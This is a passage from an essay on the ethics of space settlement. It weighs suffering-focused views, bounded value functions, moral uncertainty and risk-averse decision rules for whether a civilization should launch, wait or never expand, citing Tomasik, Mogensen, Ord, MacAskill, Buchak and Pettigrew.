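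Another argument is that nobody misses happiness that never existed. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding says he used to find a lifeless universe tragic. He reasoned that death is bad and means less life, so failing to create life must be bad too. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, and people who never exist have neither. If he is right, the three galaxies that become unreachable each year are no loss to anyone, and the already small downside of delay disappears. The essay *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* defends the more moderate position that creating happy people may be good but can't outweigh terrible lives.

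Other arguments start from how bad the worst suffering is. Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, recalls that people in South Korea buried 1.4 million pigs alive in 2011, and asks whether we would bury them ourselves if doing so let us create new happy beings. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, argues that the priority of suffering grows with its intensity, so that imposing extreme pain for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than the same trade between milder feelings. On that view, w rises with intensity. Minds built to feel more than any human would call for a higher weight than our own experience suggests, even if pleasure and pain took the same resources to produce. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly argues that even if happiness and suffering were equally intense, this would not show that they matter equally.

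The title of Tomasik's essay comes from a story by Ursula K. Le Guin about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep in a filthy locked room. Some citizens leave the city after learning of this. Tomasik thinks that anyone who sympathises with those who leave should hesitate over space settlement, which he expects to contain far more suffering for each happy life than Omelas does. Settlers could cause this suffering without wanting it, as the citizens of Omelas do.

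The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld uses a similar story by William James to argue that some suffering is beyond compensation. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, isn't persuaded. He suspects that we admire those who walk away because they refuse to take part in wronging a child. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it can't be a way of improving the outcome. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, though rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that her misery outweighs everything else. Mayerfeld says that his intuition survives changes of this kind. The example of the pigs has the same problem, since most people would refuse to bury an animal alive whatever they thought about the total balance of happiness and suffering.

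Tomasik's own views have moved a good deal. In 2006 he accepted Omelas, by 2013 he thought happiness had no value in itself, and in 2022 he gave it a tiny amount. If careful people change their weights this much, the weight is one of the things a civilization might want to settle before launching. Suppose it thinks weights of 1 and 10 are equally likely to be correct, and averages over them. Launching after the wait is then worth 0.3 − 0.05 × 5.5, or about 0.03. If the wait also revealed the right weight, the civilization would launch at 1 and stay home at 10, which is worth 0.125. (Averaging assumes that both moral views can share one scale, and some philosophers doubt this.)

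### An argument for a threshold

Mogensen shows that two plausible claims lead to a threshold. He doesn't endorse this result, but is interested in what we would have to give up to avoid it.

The first claim is that some number of lives spent in agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that adding enough lives that are not worth living, even if each is only slightly bad, can always outweigh the good of adding excellent lives.

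By the second claim, for any number of blissful lives, some number of slightly bad lives would more than cancel them. By the first claim, ten billion lives of agony are worse than those slightly bad lives, so they would more than cancel the blissful lives too. No number of blissful lives could therefore compensate for the agony.

The argument can be extended from ten billion lives of agony to one. If one life of agony were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives, two would be no worse than 2k, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion times k. That contradicts the first claim. A single life of agony must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad lives, and no amount of bliss can make up for it.

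The proof assumes that we can always rank two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that lives common to both sides of a comparison don't affect it. Mogensen finds the first assumption the easiest to drop, but dropping it only returns the threshold to the original ten billion lives of agony, which no amount of happiness could compensate for. He cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. If one in a billion billion of them lived in agony, the total would reach that threshold, and even very good settlers would struggle to prevent this. If suffering simply had 10 times the weight of happiness, whether the future was good overall wouldn't depend on whether we settled one galaxy or a billion similar ones. With a fixed threshold it does, because expansion itself adds lives of agony and brings the total closer to the threshold.

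The more promising responses reject one of the two claims. We could say that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, which philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Or we could say that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory that does this by giving each life two scores, the first for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and the second for minor pleasures and pains. The theory adds up each score separately and uses the second total only to break ties in the first. A world with totals of 1 and −1,000,000 would then be better than an empty one. The first response seems easier to accept, because the claim it rejects rests on our feelings about enormous numbers, and Ord points out that we can barely feel the difference between a million sufferers and a billion.

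### Objections and replies

Ord objects to each version in the table separately. He argues that under the absolute version it wouldn't matter if a utopia lost nearly all its joy, as long as nobody suffered, and that the lexical version would have us destroy that joy to save one inhabitant from pricking her thumb on a rose. Few suffering-focused writers defend a view that puts preventing a pinprick above any amount of joy, so these objections mostly explain why people move to thresholds or weights.

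Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, is an exception, since he believes there is no happiness to weigh. When he examines his own best moments, he finds relief and excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. If that were true of everyone, no attainable future would be worth more than 0, and launching could be better than staying home only if it reduced suffering. He concedes that people who report positive experiences needn't be misremembering, and that the disagreement may be about how to label what they feel. That seems a weak reason to give up a universe full of people who would call their lives wonderful.

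Ord argues against thresholds using a sequence of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. For example, if there are 100 steps and each makes the pain at most ten times as bad, agony is at most 10^100 times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a large enough amount outweighs agony. A defender of thresholds has to say either that a barely noticeable change somewhere in the sequence makes the pain infinitely worse, or that extra happiness stops adding up at some point. She might place that change where pain becomes unbearable, but the pain just below that point is almost as bad.

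This is a strong objection to a literal threshold, and it also counts against Mogensen's first claim, which contains a jump of the same kind. But it changes little in practice. Someone who lowers the weight on suffering from infinity to a trillion still won't accept a launch in the base example until the chance of the bad future is below about 3 in 10 trillion.

Ord objects to the weak version by arguing that "suffering counts double" has no clear meaning unless something puts happiness and suffering on the same scale. In a short video reply, Benthamite suggests basing the scale on matter. One unit of happiness would be that of the happiest brain possible from a certain number of particles, and one unit of suffering would be that of the most miserable brain possible from the same number. The proposal shows that a weight can be coherent, but not which weight is right, and nobody can build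 either brain.

Ord's favorite objection applies to every version of this view. People choose to suffer for the sake of later happiness when they train at the gym or work hard to afford something they want. If everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, a view that weights suffering more than twice as heavily rules out the trade even though it would benefit everyone. This is a problem for a theory that applies the extra weight within a single life. It matters less for a launch, because the beings who suffered in a settled universe would mostly be different from those who flourished. A person can consistently let people choose to suffer for their own later happiness and still refuse to make some suffer for the happiness of others.

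The most famous objection is that negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, to prevent all later suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in 1955 against his own theory, and R. N. Smart published the English version in 1958. Popper answered that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy. According to *Short Review on Part I*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosophers Clark Wolf and Mayerfeld combine a duty to reduce suffering with other duties, such as not killing people. Mogensen adds that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do.

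Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has the same problem, since it implies that we should kill everyone if we could replace them with beings whose total welfare was slightly higher. He finds that worse than killing to prevent suffering. He also argues that killing all humans might not reduce suffering, since wild animals would remain and a new civilization could evolve and spread. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism.

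Whichever side is right about the world-destruction argument, much of its horror comes from the killing, and a civilization that stays home kills nobody. Declining to launch is closer to declining to have children. People who feel sure that a flourishing universe would be worth having despite some terrible lives in it have a reason to reject very high weights on suffering, but the world-destruction argument adds no further reason.

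### When waiting is only second best

For someone who gives suffering a high weight or applies a threshold, the best plan is never to launch. Waiting is still better than launching now, mainly because people may reduce the risk or decide not to go. The delay itself prevents very little harm, since it spares only the few galaxies that move out of reach in the meantime.

Tomasik doubts that they would change their minds in the right direction. He thinks people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would mostly use it to run more minds, and that suffering-focused values lose out to the urge to create life. In the example, people who give suffering a weight of 1 would launch even after reflection ended in dispute, since they would value the launch at 0.09. Someone who gives it a weight of 10 would value the same launch at −1.8. Waiting with the option to cancel is worth 0.16 to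 her if she decides whether to launch, but −0.2 if they decide.

Better information would narrow this gap. If people knew that a launch would lead to the future worth −1, both sides would cancel it. Althaus suspects that many more futures would strike nearly everybody as terrible than as excellent. If so, a delay that reveals where a launch would lead is valuable to suffering-focused people even when others are in charge. They should be less enthusiastic about a delay that only makes everyone more confident.

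Preventing expansion forever would also be hard. Tomasik thinks that only a collapse of society or a world government that bans technology could stop it permanently, and that most people would regard either as a dystopia. Even a benign government of this kind would probably fall eventually. If a ban had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, it would have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but almost no chance of lasting 100,000. A policy of never launching may therefore only delay expansion for an unknown time, after which whoever breaks the ban decides what to do. So people who favour a ban have good reason to care about how the civilization's values develop in the meantime.

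### Expansion as rescue

Even a strict negative utilitarian would support an expedition that prevented more suffering than it caused. If animals on other worlds live as badly as many on Earth seem to, we should compare expansion with a future in which their suffering continues, not with an empty one. David Pearce's proposed rescue missions are based on this idea.

The exception is sound in principle but depends on much that nobody knows. Tomasik expects most life elsewhere to resemble bacteria or plants, and he notes that small capsules of living cells are easier to send than machines that can relieve an ecosystem's suffering. Many more planets may also be able to support life than already do. A civilization able to do both could therefore spread suffering more easily than remove it.

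The larger danger is that rescuers settle around the star and use its energy to run far more minds than its planets ever held. If a mission has a 1 in 10 chance of removing one unit of suffering and a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a settlement that causes 1,000 units, then on average it removes 0.1 units and adds 1.

Delay does matter more when there are victims to rescue, because they suffer in the meantime. If the animals on some planet will otherwise suffer for another billion years, rescuers who set out 1,000 years later fail to prevent a millionth of that suffering. This is five times the share of galaxies lost over the same period but still tiny, and the civilization could use the time to look for inhabited planets with telescopes. The journey to most of the reachable universe takes billions of years, so rescuers could hardly know before leaving whether they would find anyone to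 rescue. The case for rescue is therefore much stronger for a small mission to a nearby world with known victims, using machines that can't found a settlement, than for a general launch.

Suffering-focused people might also support expansion to keep crueller aliens out, though in Tomasik's example the chance of aliens coming instead had to exceed 75 percent. He then varies how bad a runaway AI would be, assuming that aliens are as likely as humans to produce one. If it caused no suffering, the required chance of alien settlement would fall only to 50 percent. If it were worth −10, the required chance would rise to about 95 percent, a level of confidence that is hard to reach when no one has observed any aliens.

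### Accepting expansion in return for safeguards

Tomasik advises accepting expansion in return for safeguards. He predicts that those who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power, and that they will tend to be the people who most want to expand. He therefore thinks suffering reducers are much more likely to influence expansion than to stop it. For example, he would ask settlers not to spread wildlife or run simulations or programs that suffer.

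In the base example, at a weight of 10, preventing a launch would raise the expected value by 0.7, from −0.7 to 0. Safeguards that halved the chance of the bad future would raise it by 0.5, so resistance would be the better choice only if it had more than a 71 percent chance of success. If the safeguards reduced the chance of the bad future only from 10 to 9 percent, the threshold would be 14 percent. Even for someone who counted only suffering, the two thresholds would be 50 percent and 10 percent.

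The bargain could require little from the other side. If the safeguards used 1 percent of all resources but halved the risk, the value of launching would rise from 0.2 to nearly 0.25 for people with a weight of 1. Delay is also a small concession, since it takes almost nothing from those who want to settle the universe and gives those who fear settlement time to make it safer or argue against it. Tomasik thinks that waiting probably produces gains large enough for the winners to compensate the losers, and that extra concessions to suffering reducers might leave everyone better off.

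Tomasik has other reasons for cooperating. Groups with different values deal with each other repeatedly, and in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies for repeated dealings were never the first to turn hostile. So Tomasik would start by cooperating, and temporarily stop if the other side gave nothing in return. He also worries that confrontation would discredit the prevention of suffering, which almost everyone now supports. And he gives about a 30 percent chance that technological progress will prevent more suffering than it causes, in which case his side would be glad not to have blocked it. Tomasik says he resisted the case for cooperation when Carl Shulman first put it to him, but later accepted it.

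The difficulty is holding the settlers to their side of the bargain once they are too far away to monitor. Suffering reducers would be unwise to accept an immediate launch in exchange for promises about distant galaxies. They should ask for terms that others can check before departure, such as research into which machines can suffer, probes that can't carry living cells, and a launch date that depends on finishing both.

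## When good has a ceiling and bad does not

Someone can give suffering and happiness equal weight, unit for unit, and still think that a launch could do far more harm than good. She would think so if she believed that each additional good thing adds less value than the last, while each additional bad thing is as bad as the first. A billionth galaxy of flourishing people would then add almost no value, but a billionth galaxy of torment would be as bad as the first.

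### Linear and bounded value

On a linear value function, twice as many good things are always worth twice as much. The calculations so far have been linear, since they took 0.02 percent off the value of the best future when 0.02 percent of the galaxies moved out of reach. On a bounded value function, value rises towards a ceiling that no amount of good can pass. A convenient formula, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) uses in a toy model, is

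value of g units of good = g / (g + 1)

One unit is worth 0.5, three units are worth 0.75, and no number of units is worth 1.

People want a ceiling mainly because linear views rank extreme gambles so highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia, a society of 100 billion happy people around one star, with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Most people would rather have the utopia. But about 10^22 stars are within reach, so on a linear view the utopia is worth roughly 10^−22 of a near-best future and the gamble about 10^−5, which is 10^17 times as much.

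*The Saturation View*, a draft by MacAskill, offers a different reason. He thinks a universe that repeated one perfect life as often as physics allowed would be poorer than one with a wide range of excellent lives. In his theory, near-copies of an experience eventually add less and less value, and total value has a ceiling because the range of good experiences is limited. In the toy model, which has nine kinds of experience, a universe with only one kind is worth at most 6 out of a possible 9.

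A ceiling affects the decision to launch only if it applies to the difference that humanity itself makes. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can see, and may contain a vast number of other civilizations. Suppose they have already produced a million units of good and the ceiling covers their good as well as ours. By the formula above, two more units from us would then add almost exactly twice as much as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such a view is linear for practical purposes.

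Views that put a ceiling on our own contribution have an odd flaw. They can lead someone to choose a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose the other civilizations are worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Plan A adds 4 in both cases, so the universe ends up worth 4 or 14. Plan B adds 14 in the first case and takes away 5 in the second, for a total of 14 or 5. Plan B is better for the universe, because it has the same chance of 14 and its worse result is 5 instead of 4. But someone with such a view prefers plan A, because she values adding 14 barely more than adding 4, and that small gain doesn't make up for the risk of taking away 5.

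### Separate totals or a single balance

Nearly every large future will contain some bad, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining it with the good. One rule, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation, subtracts the bad from the good and applies the ceiling to what is left. The other, separate aggregation, applies the ceiling to the total good, values the bad on its own, and adds the two results.

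They compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. The formula above gives these values:

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | 5 |
| Joint total, with a ceiling | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate totals, with a ceiling on good and an equal floor under bad | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Separate totals, with a ceiling on good only | −0.09 | 0.83 |

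With a joint total, the bad unit hardly matters, because 9 units of good are nearly as close to the ceiling as 10. With separate totals, the smaller future is better, because the extra 5 units of good add less than 0.1 and the bad unit subtracts at least 0.5. If bad has no floor, the larger future is worse than nothing, even though it contains ten times as much good as bad.

On a cosmic scale, using even a tiny share of resources badly can greatly reduce a future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that common-sense utopia in a single star system gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and that good and bad are symmetrical. One star system's worth of bad things then gets at least halfway to the floor. If a civilization settles all 10^22 stars and uses one part in 10^22 of its resources badly, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad subtracts at least 0.5. The total is below 0.5, so the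 future no longer counts as what they call mostly great. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

That calculation still limited how bad the bad things could be. If there were no such limit and the unit were a star system, one star system of bad would cancel all the good in the universe, and two would make the future worth −1. The earlier example with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, spread across all the reachable stars, would contain 10^12 star systems' worth of bad and be worth about minus a trillion. No amount of happiness could then make up for enough suffering, as on the threshold views, but here because the value of happiness is limited.

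### Scale tipping

Joint totals avoid this extreme sensitivity to tiny amounts of bad, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find them implausible for another reason, which they call scale tipping. Suppose N units of good exactly balance one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of bad and N million galaxies of good then has a balance of 0, so it is exactly as good as extinction. Now add one common-sense utopia around one more star. The balance rises to one star system of good, which is enough to make the whole future mostly great, or at least half as good as the best, even though it still contains a million galaxies of misery.

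The objection seems strong, but some views that let good and bad offset each other before applying a ceiling avoid it. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the subject, describes variable value theories, which consider both total and average well-being. In a simple version, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that levels off. If N is 1, the two million galaxies in the example contain about 10^18 stars and have an average welfare of 0. One more happy star system raises that average by about one part in 10^18, so the value of the future barely changes.

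The drawback is that how much value a planet adds then depends on how life is going everywhere else. *The Saturation View* points out that, on the version proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, the combined value of two populations almost never equals the sum of their separate values.

### Does bad need a floor?

A floor on bad, though it seems a natural match for a ceiling on good, would make additional suffering matter very little in a universe that already contained a lot of it. Suppose 1,000 star systems are full of torment, and good and bad both level off according to the formula above. Doubling the torment would lower the value by only 0.0005, while adding a thousandth of a star system of happiness would raise it by about 0.001, so doing both would count as an improvement. Joint totals have a similar problem, since an even gamble between cancelling the torment and multiplying it by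 any number would count as better than leaving it unchanged. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that any meaningful floor is implausible, and that a view with separate totals and no floor is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view.

MacAskill takes the other side in *The Saturation View*, where he treats good and bad symmetrically by default. He thinks that a view with a ceiling and no floor is "extremely negative-leaning" and brings back the extreme gambles that the ceiling was meant to avoid. On such a view, a billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minute chance of some mildly bad lives. However small the chance, enough of those lives would outweigh the suffering. Adding a floor would mean that more suffering counts for little in a world that is already very bad. He sees no way to avoid both problems without giving up on maximizing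 expected value, and he calls the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory.

He also asks whether variety makes bad things worse. He compares a hell where every inhabitant suffers a different torture with one where they all suffer the worst of those tortures. MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking the varied hell is worse, which would be a reason to treat the badness of repeated suffering as levelling off too. In replies to critics that share the draft's title, MacAskill (2026) allows for a version of the view with many kinds of good and only one kind of bad, so that variety would not make suffering worse.

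A compromise would be to give bad a very low floor. MacAskill suggests that if the floor were astronomically low, additional suffering would count for little only in worlds so extreme that our intuitions about them may be unreliable. A civilization deciding whether to launch could then treat bad as having no floor, unless its worst possible future came close to that floor.

### What a ceiling does to the cost of delay

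Delay loses much less value if good has a ceiling. In the base example, a million-year wait loses 0.02 percent of the galaxies, which on a linear view takes 0.0002 off the value of the best future. With a ceiling, and a star system as the unit in the formula above, the wait takes off only about 2 × 10^−26. Even a civilization that waited 150 billion years, until it could reach only the Local Group, would lose very little. If the Local Group contained a trillion stars, filling them with good lives would still get within one part in a trillion of the ceiling.

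But the danger of a launch stays almost as large as before. If bad has no floor, a future full of suffering shrinks only in proportion to the galaxies lost, so after a million years it could still be 99.98 percent as bad. Suppose the civilization waits that long, learns nothing and then launches. With the usual probabilities, and a bad future worth −1, the expected value is

0.3 − 0.1 × 0.9998 = 0.20002

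compared with 0.2 for launching at once. On a linear view the same useless wait would lower the value to 0.19996. The ceiling therefore turns delay itself into a gain, though a tiny one. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over the whole million years would cancel it, so a civilization would still need to learn something to have a good reason to wait.

The same reasoning supports a small expansion over a large one. A launch confined to a single galaxy would keep nearly all the value of the best future and risk only one 20-billionth of the harm, so it would be worth almost 0.3. On this view, unlike a linear one, a risk-neutral chooser should therefore want a limited settlement if she can trust its inhabitants not to spread.

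These results depend on how soon good levels off. If a universe full of flourishing lives would get only halfway to the ceiling, losing 0.02 percent of the galaxies would reduce its value by about 0.01 percent. MacAskill's ceiling might be hard to approach, because he thinks a nearly perfect universe would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. In his view, filling every galaxy with joyful and varied but recognisably human lives might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. If the ceiling is that distant, a civilization should expect delay to reduce value by nearly as much as it would on a linear view, which is still very little.

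### Views that may favour extinction

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a view with a ceiling on value but no floor, or a very low one, may favour extinction. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels the value of a nearly certain best future. They make this point about joint totals, but it also applies to separate totals.

In the base example, if the worst future is worth −10,000, launching now is worth about −1,000. Halving the chance of that future still leaves about −500. Launching becomes better than an empty universe only when the chance falls below 0.003 percent. If every 1,000 years of reflection halved the chance, getting there would take almost 12,000 years. A final review would have to catch more than 99.9 percent of bad futures, since one that caught 99.9 percent and approved every good future would still leave an expected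 value of −0.7.

As before, extinction looks better than survival only if someone will launch anyway, before the danger has fallen far enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the view might not favour extinction if aliens would probably settle the same galaxies and be more likely than us to make them terrible. They still think favouring extinction counts against these views.

### Putting moral views on a common scale

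A civilization may be unsure whether value is linear, or whether bad has a floor. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three views:

| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

She can choose a safe option or an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If the near-best future and the dystopia take the best and worst values in the table, the ambitious option has the higher expected value on the linear view, at 0.6 against 0.05.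 The safe option has the higher expected value on the view with a ceiling and a floor, at 0.77 against 0.6, and on the view with only a ceiling, at 0.77 against −999.3.

To combine these verdicts, she has to decide how a unit on one view compares with a unit on another. The views don't settle this, because multiplying a whole column by 10,000 leaves that view's ranking of every gamble unchanged. If she uses the obvious method and averages the numbers as they stand, she assumes that the step from extinction to the best future matters equally on all three views, and the safe option wins easily.

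Another method compares the views in pairs. The linear view and the ceiling-only view agree about every choice that involves only bad things, so we might assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. That future is then worth −10,000 on the linear view too, which raises the best future on that view to 10,000. The two bounded views agree about every choice that involves only good things, so their best futures both stay at 1. The linear view then has by far the most at stake, so the ambitious option comes out best.

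The table shows how the options fare under five methods. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because each method uses its own units. The last column shows how much weight the worst future gets relative to the best one after averaging.

| What is equal across the views | Safe option | Ambitious option | Worst future relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | 3,334 |
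| The gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| The standard deviation of the values | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Good or bad, compared in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | 2.0 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these methods, someone who heard the news should have cut the weight of the linear view to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in choices whose effects hadn't changed, which does seem absurd.

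The fourth method, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call variance voting in *Moral Uncertainty*, stops any view from having more at stake in general than the others. But the result depends on how likely each future is assumed to be. In the row above, the table's four futures are equally likely, and the ambitious option comes out slightly ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill used their own assumptions and found the safe option slightly ahead.

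Averaging also has a more general weakness. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that choosing the option with the best average across moral views lets improbable but extreme possibilities dominate, just as expected value does with ordinary uncertainty. Under the first method, someone who gave the ceiling-only view even a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right, and divided the rest of her credence between the other two views, would choose the safe option. Under the pairwise method, a credence of about 8 percent in the linear view is enough for the ambitious option to win, if she divides the rest equally. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, had already warned against drawing practical advice directly from moral uncertainty, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare theories.

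The choice between launching now and waiting is less sensitive to the method. If waiting halves the chance of the worst future and leaves the chance of the best one at 0.3, it is better on all three views, and therefore on any common scale. Whether to launch at all depends on the method. In the base example, launching now is worse than staying home if the worst future has a weight above 3. Four of the methods keep the weight below that limit, but the first gives a weight more than 1,000 times the limit. In the introduction to Forethought's series, MacAskill gives a personal estimate that moral uncertainty should make bad things count for 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. At those weights, launching now would be worse than staying home, though he suspects that work on capturing more of the good is generally the higher priority.

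The choice of method would also matter if waiting made good futures less likely. Suppose waiting lowered the chance of the worst future by five percentage points. If the worst future counts 1.5 times as much as the best, waiting is still worthwhile as long as the chance of the best future falls by less than 7.5 points. At a ratio of 2, the limit is 10 points. At a ratio of 3,334, waiting would be worthwhile even if it removed all chance of the best future.

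## Risk-averse and cautious decision rules

Two people can agree on how good and how likely every possible future is and still disagree about whether to launch, because one of them is risk-averse. Risk aversion is different from giving suffering extra moral weight. Suppose a future is certain to contain one unit of happiness and one unit of equally intense suffering. Someone who gives suffering double weight values it at −1, while someone who is only risk-averse values it at 0, since nothing about it is uncertain. Now suppose a civilization can choose between a future worth 0.5 for certain and an even chance of the best future or an empty one, with no suffering in any of them. Giving suffering extra weight doesn't affect this choice, but a risk-averse person takes the certain option.

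The two attitudes can also support the same conclusion for different reasons. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that even a risk-neutral person might prefer extinction to survival if the worst pain is worse than the best pleasure is good. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, we have to assume that the worst pain is as bad as the best pleasure is good.

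### Two ways to represent risk aversion

The traditional way to model risk aversion is with a concave utility function, which rises less and less steeply as outcomes improve. The chooser still takes a probability-weighted average, but of utilities instead of values. In the base example, launching now has a 0.3 chance of leading to a future worth 1, a 0.1 chance of one worth −1, and otherwise leads to one worth 0. If utility falls w times as far between 0 and −1 as it rises between 0 and 1, launching now scores 0.3 − 0.1w. The same formula applies to someone who gives the bad future a moral weight of w, so in this example the two people would make the same choices.

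Some philosophers think concave utility doesn't account for all rational risk aversion. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems rational to choose the first. Concave utility can't explain that choice, because it would require each additional species to please her less than the last.

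Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, uses a theory that allows for Sheila's choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. The chooser starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the score is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

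The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts as 25 percent, so the riskier reserve is worth 25 birds to Sheila. This function gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half.

Buchak's defence is that people who pursue a goal under uncertainty want both to keep the bad possibilities from being too bad and to have a chance of something very good, and no argument shows how they must trade one for the other. She thinks that giving the worse half about five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution, and r(p) = p^2.5 gives roughly that weighting. She also observes that risk attitudes matter little to people who take the same small gamble many times, because their results end up close to the average. Risk attitudes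 matter a great deal for an irreversible launch, because it happens only once and the stakes are enormous.

### The base example with a squared function

Using r(p) = p², launching now scores

−1 + 0.9² + 0.3² = −1 + 0.81 + 0.09 = −0.10

After a million-year wait that halves the chance of the bad future, launching scores

−1 + 0.95² + 0.3² = −1 + 0.9025 + 0.09 = −0.0075

Never launching scores 0. The galaxies lost during the wait change the second score by less than two millionths. A risk-neutral chooser would score the same three options 0.2, 0.25 and 0. Most of the difference comes from the best future, whose 0.3 chance counts as 0.09 under the risk-averse rule.

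If b is the chance of the bad future, launching beats the empty future only if (1 − b)² + 0.09 is greater than 1, which requires b below about 4.6 percent. The wait in the example lowers b to 5 percent, which is almost enough. If every 1,000 years of reflection halved b, it would fall below the threshold after about 1,100 years.

The calculations so far assume that the civilization launches after the wait regardless of what it has learned. If it launches only when reflection ends in agreement, as in the earlier example, it has a 0.24 chance of the best future and a 0.008 chance of the bad one. This plan scores −1 + 0.992² + 0.24², or about 0.04, which is better than never launching, which scores 0 at every level of risk aversion. The table repeats the calculation for milder and stronger risk aversion.

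| Risk function | Launch now | Wait, then launch regardless | Wait, then launch only if people agree | Chance of the bad future at which launching breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (risk-neutral) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 30% |
| p^1.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 11.3% |
| p² | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 4.6% |
| p^2.5 | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 2.0% |

Risk aversion also makes a poor review more useful. A review that catches 80 percent of bad futures but wrongly rejects 30 percent of the best ones is worthless to a risk-neutral civilization. With the squared function, the civilization would stay home if it had no review. Following this one scores about 0.005, slightly better than staying home.

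### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

If a risk-averse civilization should refuse to launch because the gamble is too dangerous, perhaps it should refuse to go on existing for the same reason. Pettigrew develops this thought with four possible futures. He measures them in years of life lived with extraordinary pleasure:

| Future | Value | Present probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
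| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a donor can support either a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or one that raises the chance of a peaceful and painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. For a risk-neutral donor, the first charity is clearly better because it adds about a billion years of wonderful life on average.

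Pettigrew finds that the order reverses for a donor whose risk function is p^1.5, which is milder than the squared function. In ordinary expected value, the happy future contributes 10^14 and the miserable one takes away only 10^12. The risk function cuts the weight on the tiny chance of the happy future by more than 99 percent, so that future contributes only about 3 × 10^11. It also raises the weight on the tiny chance of the miserable future by half, so that future takes away 1.5 × 10^12. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, so making extinction more likely ranks best and making it less likely ranks worst.

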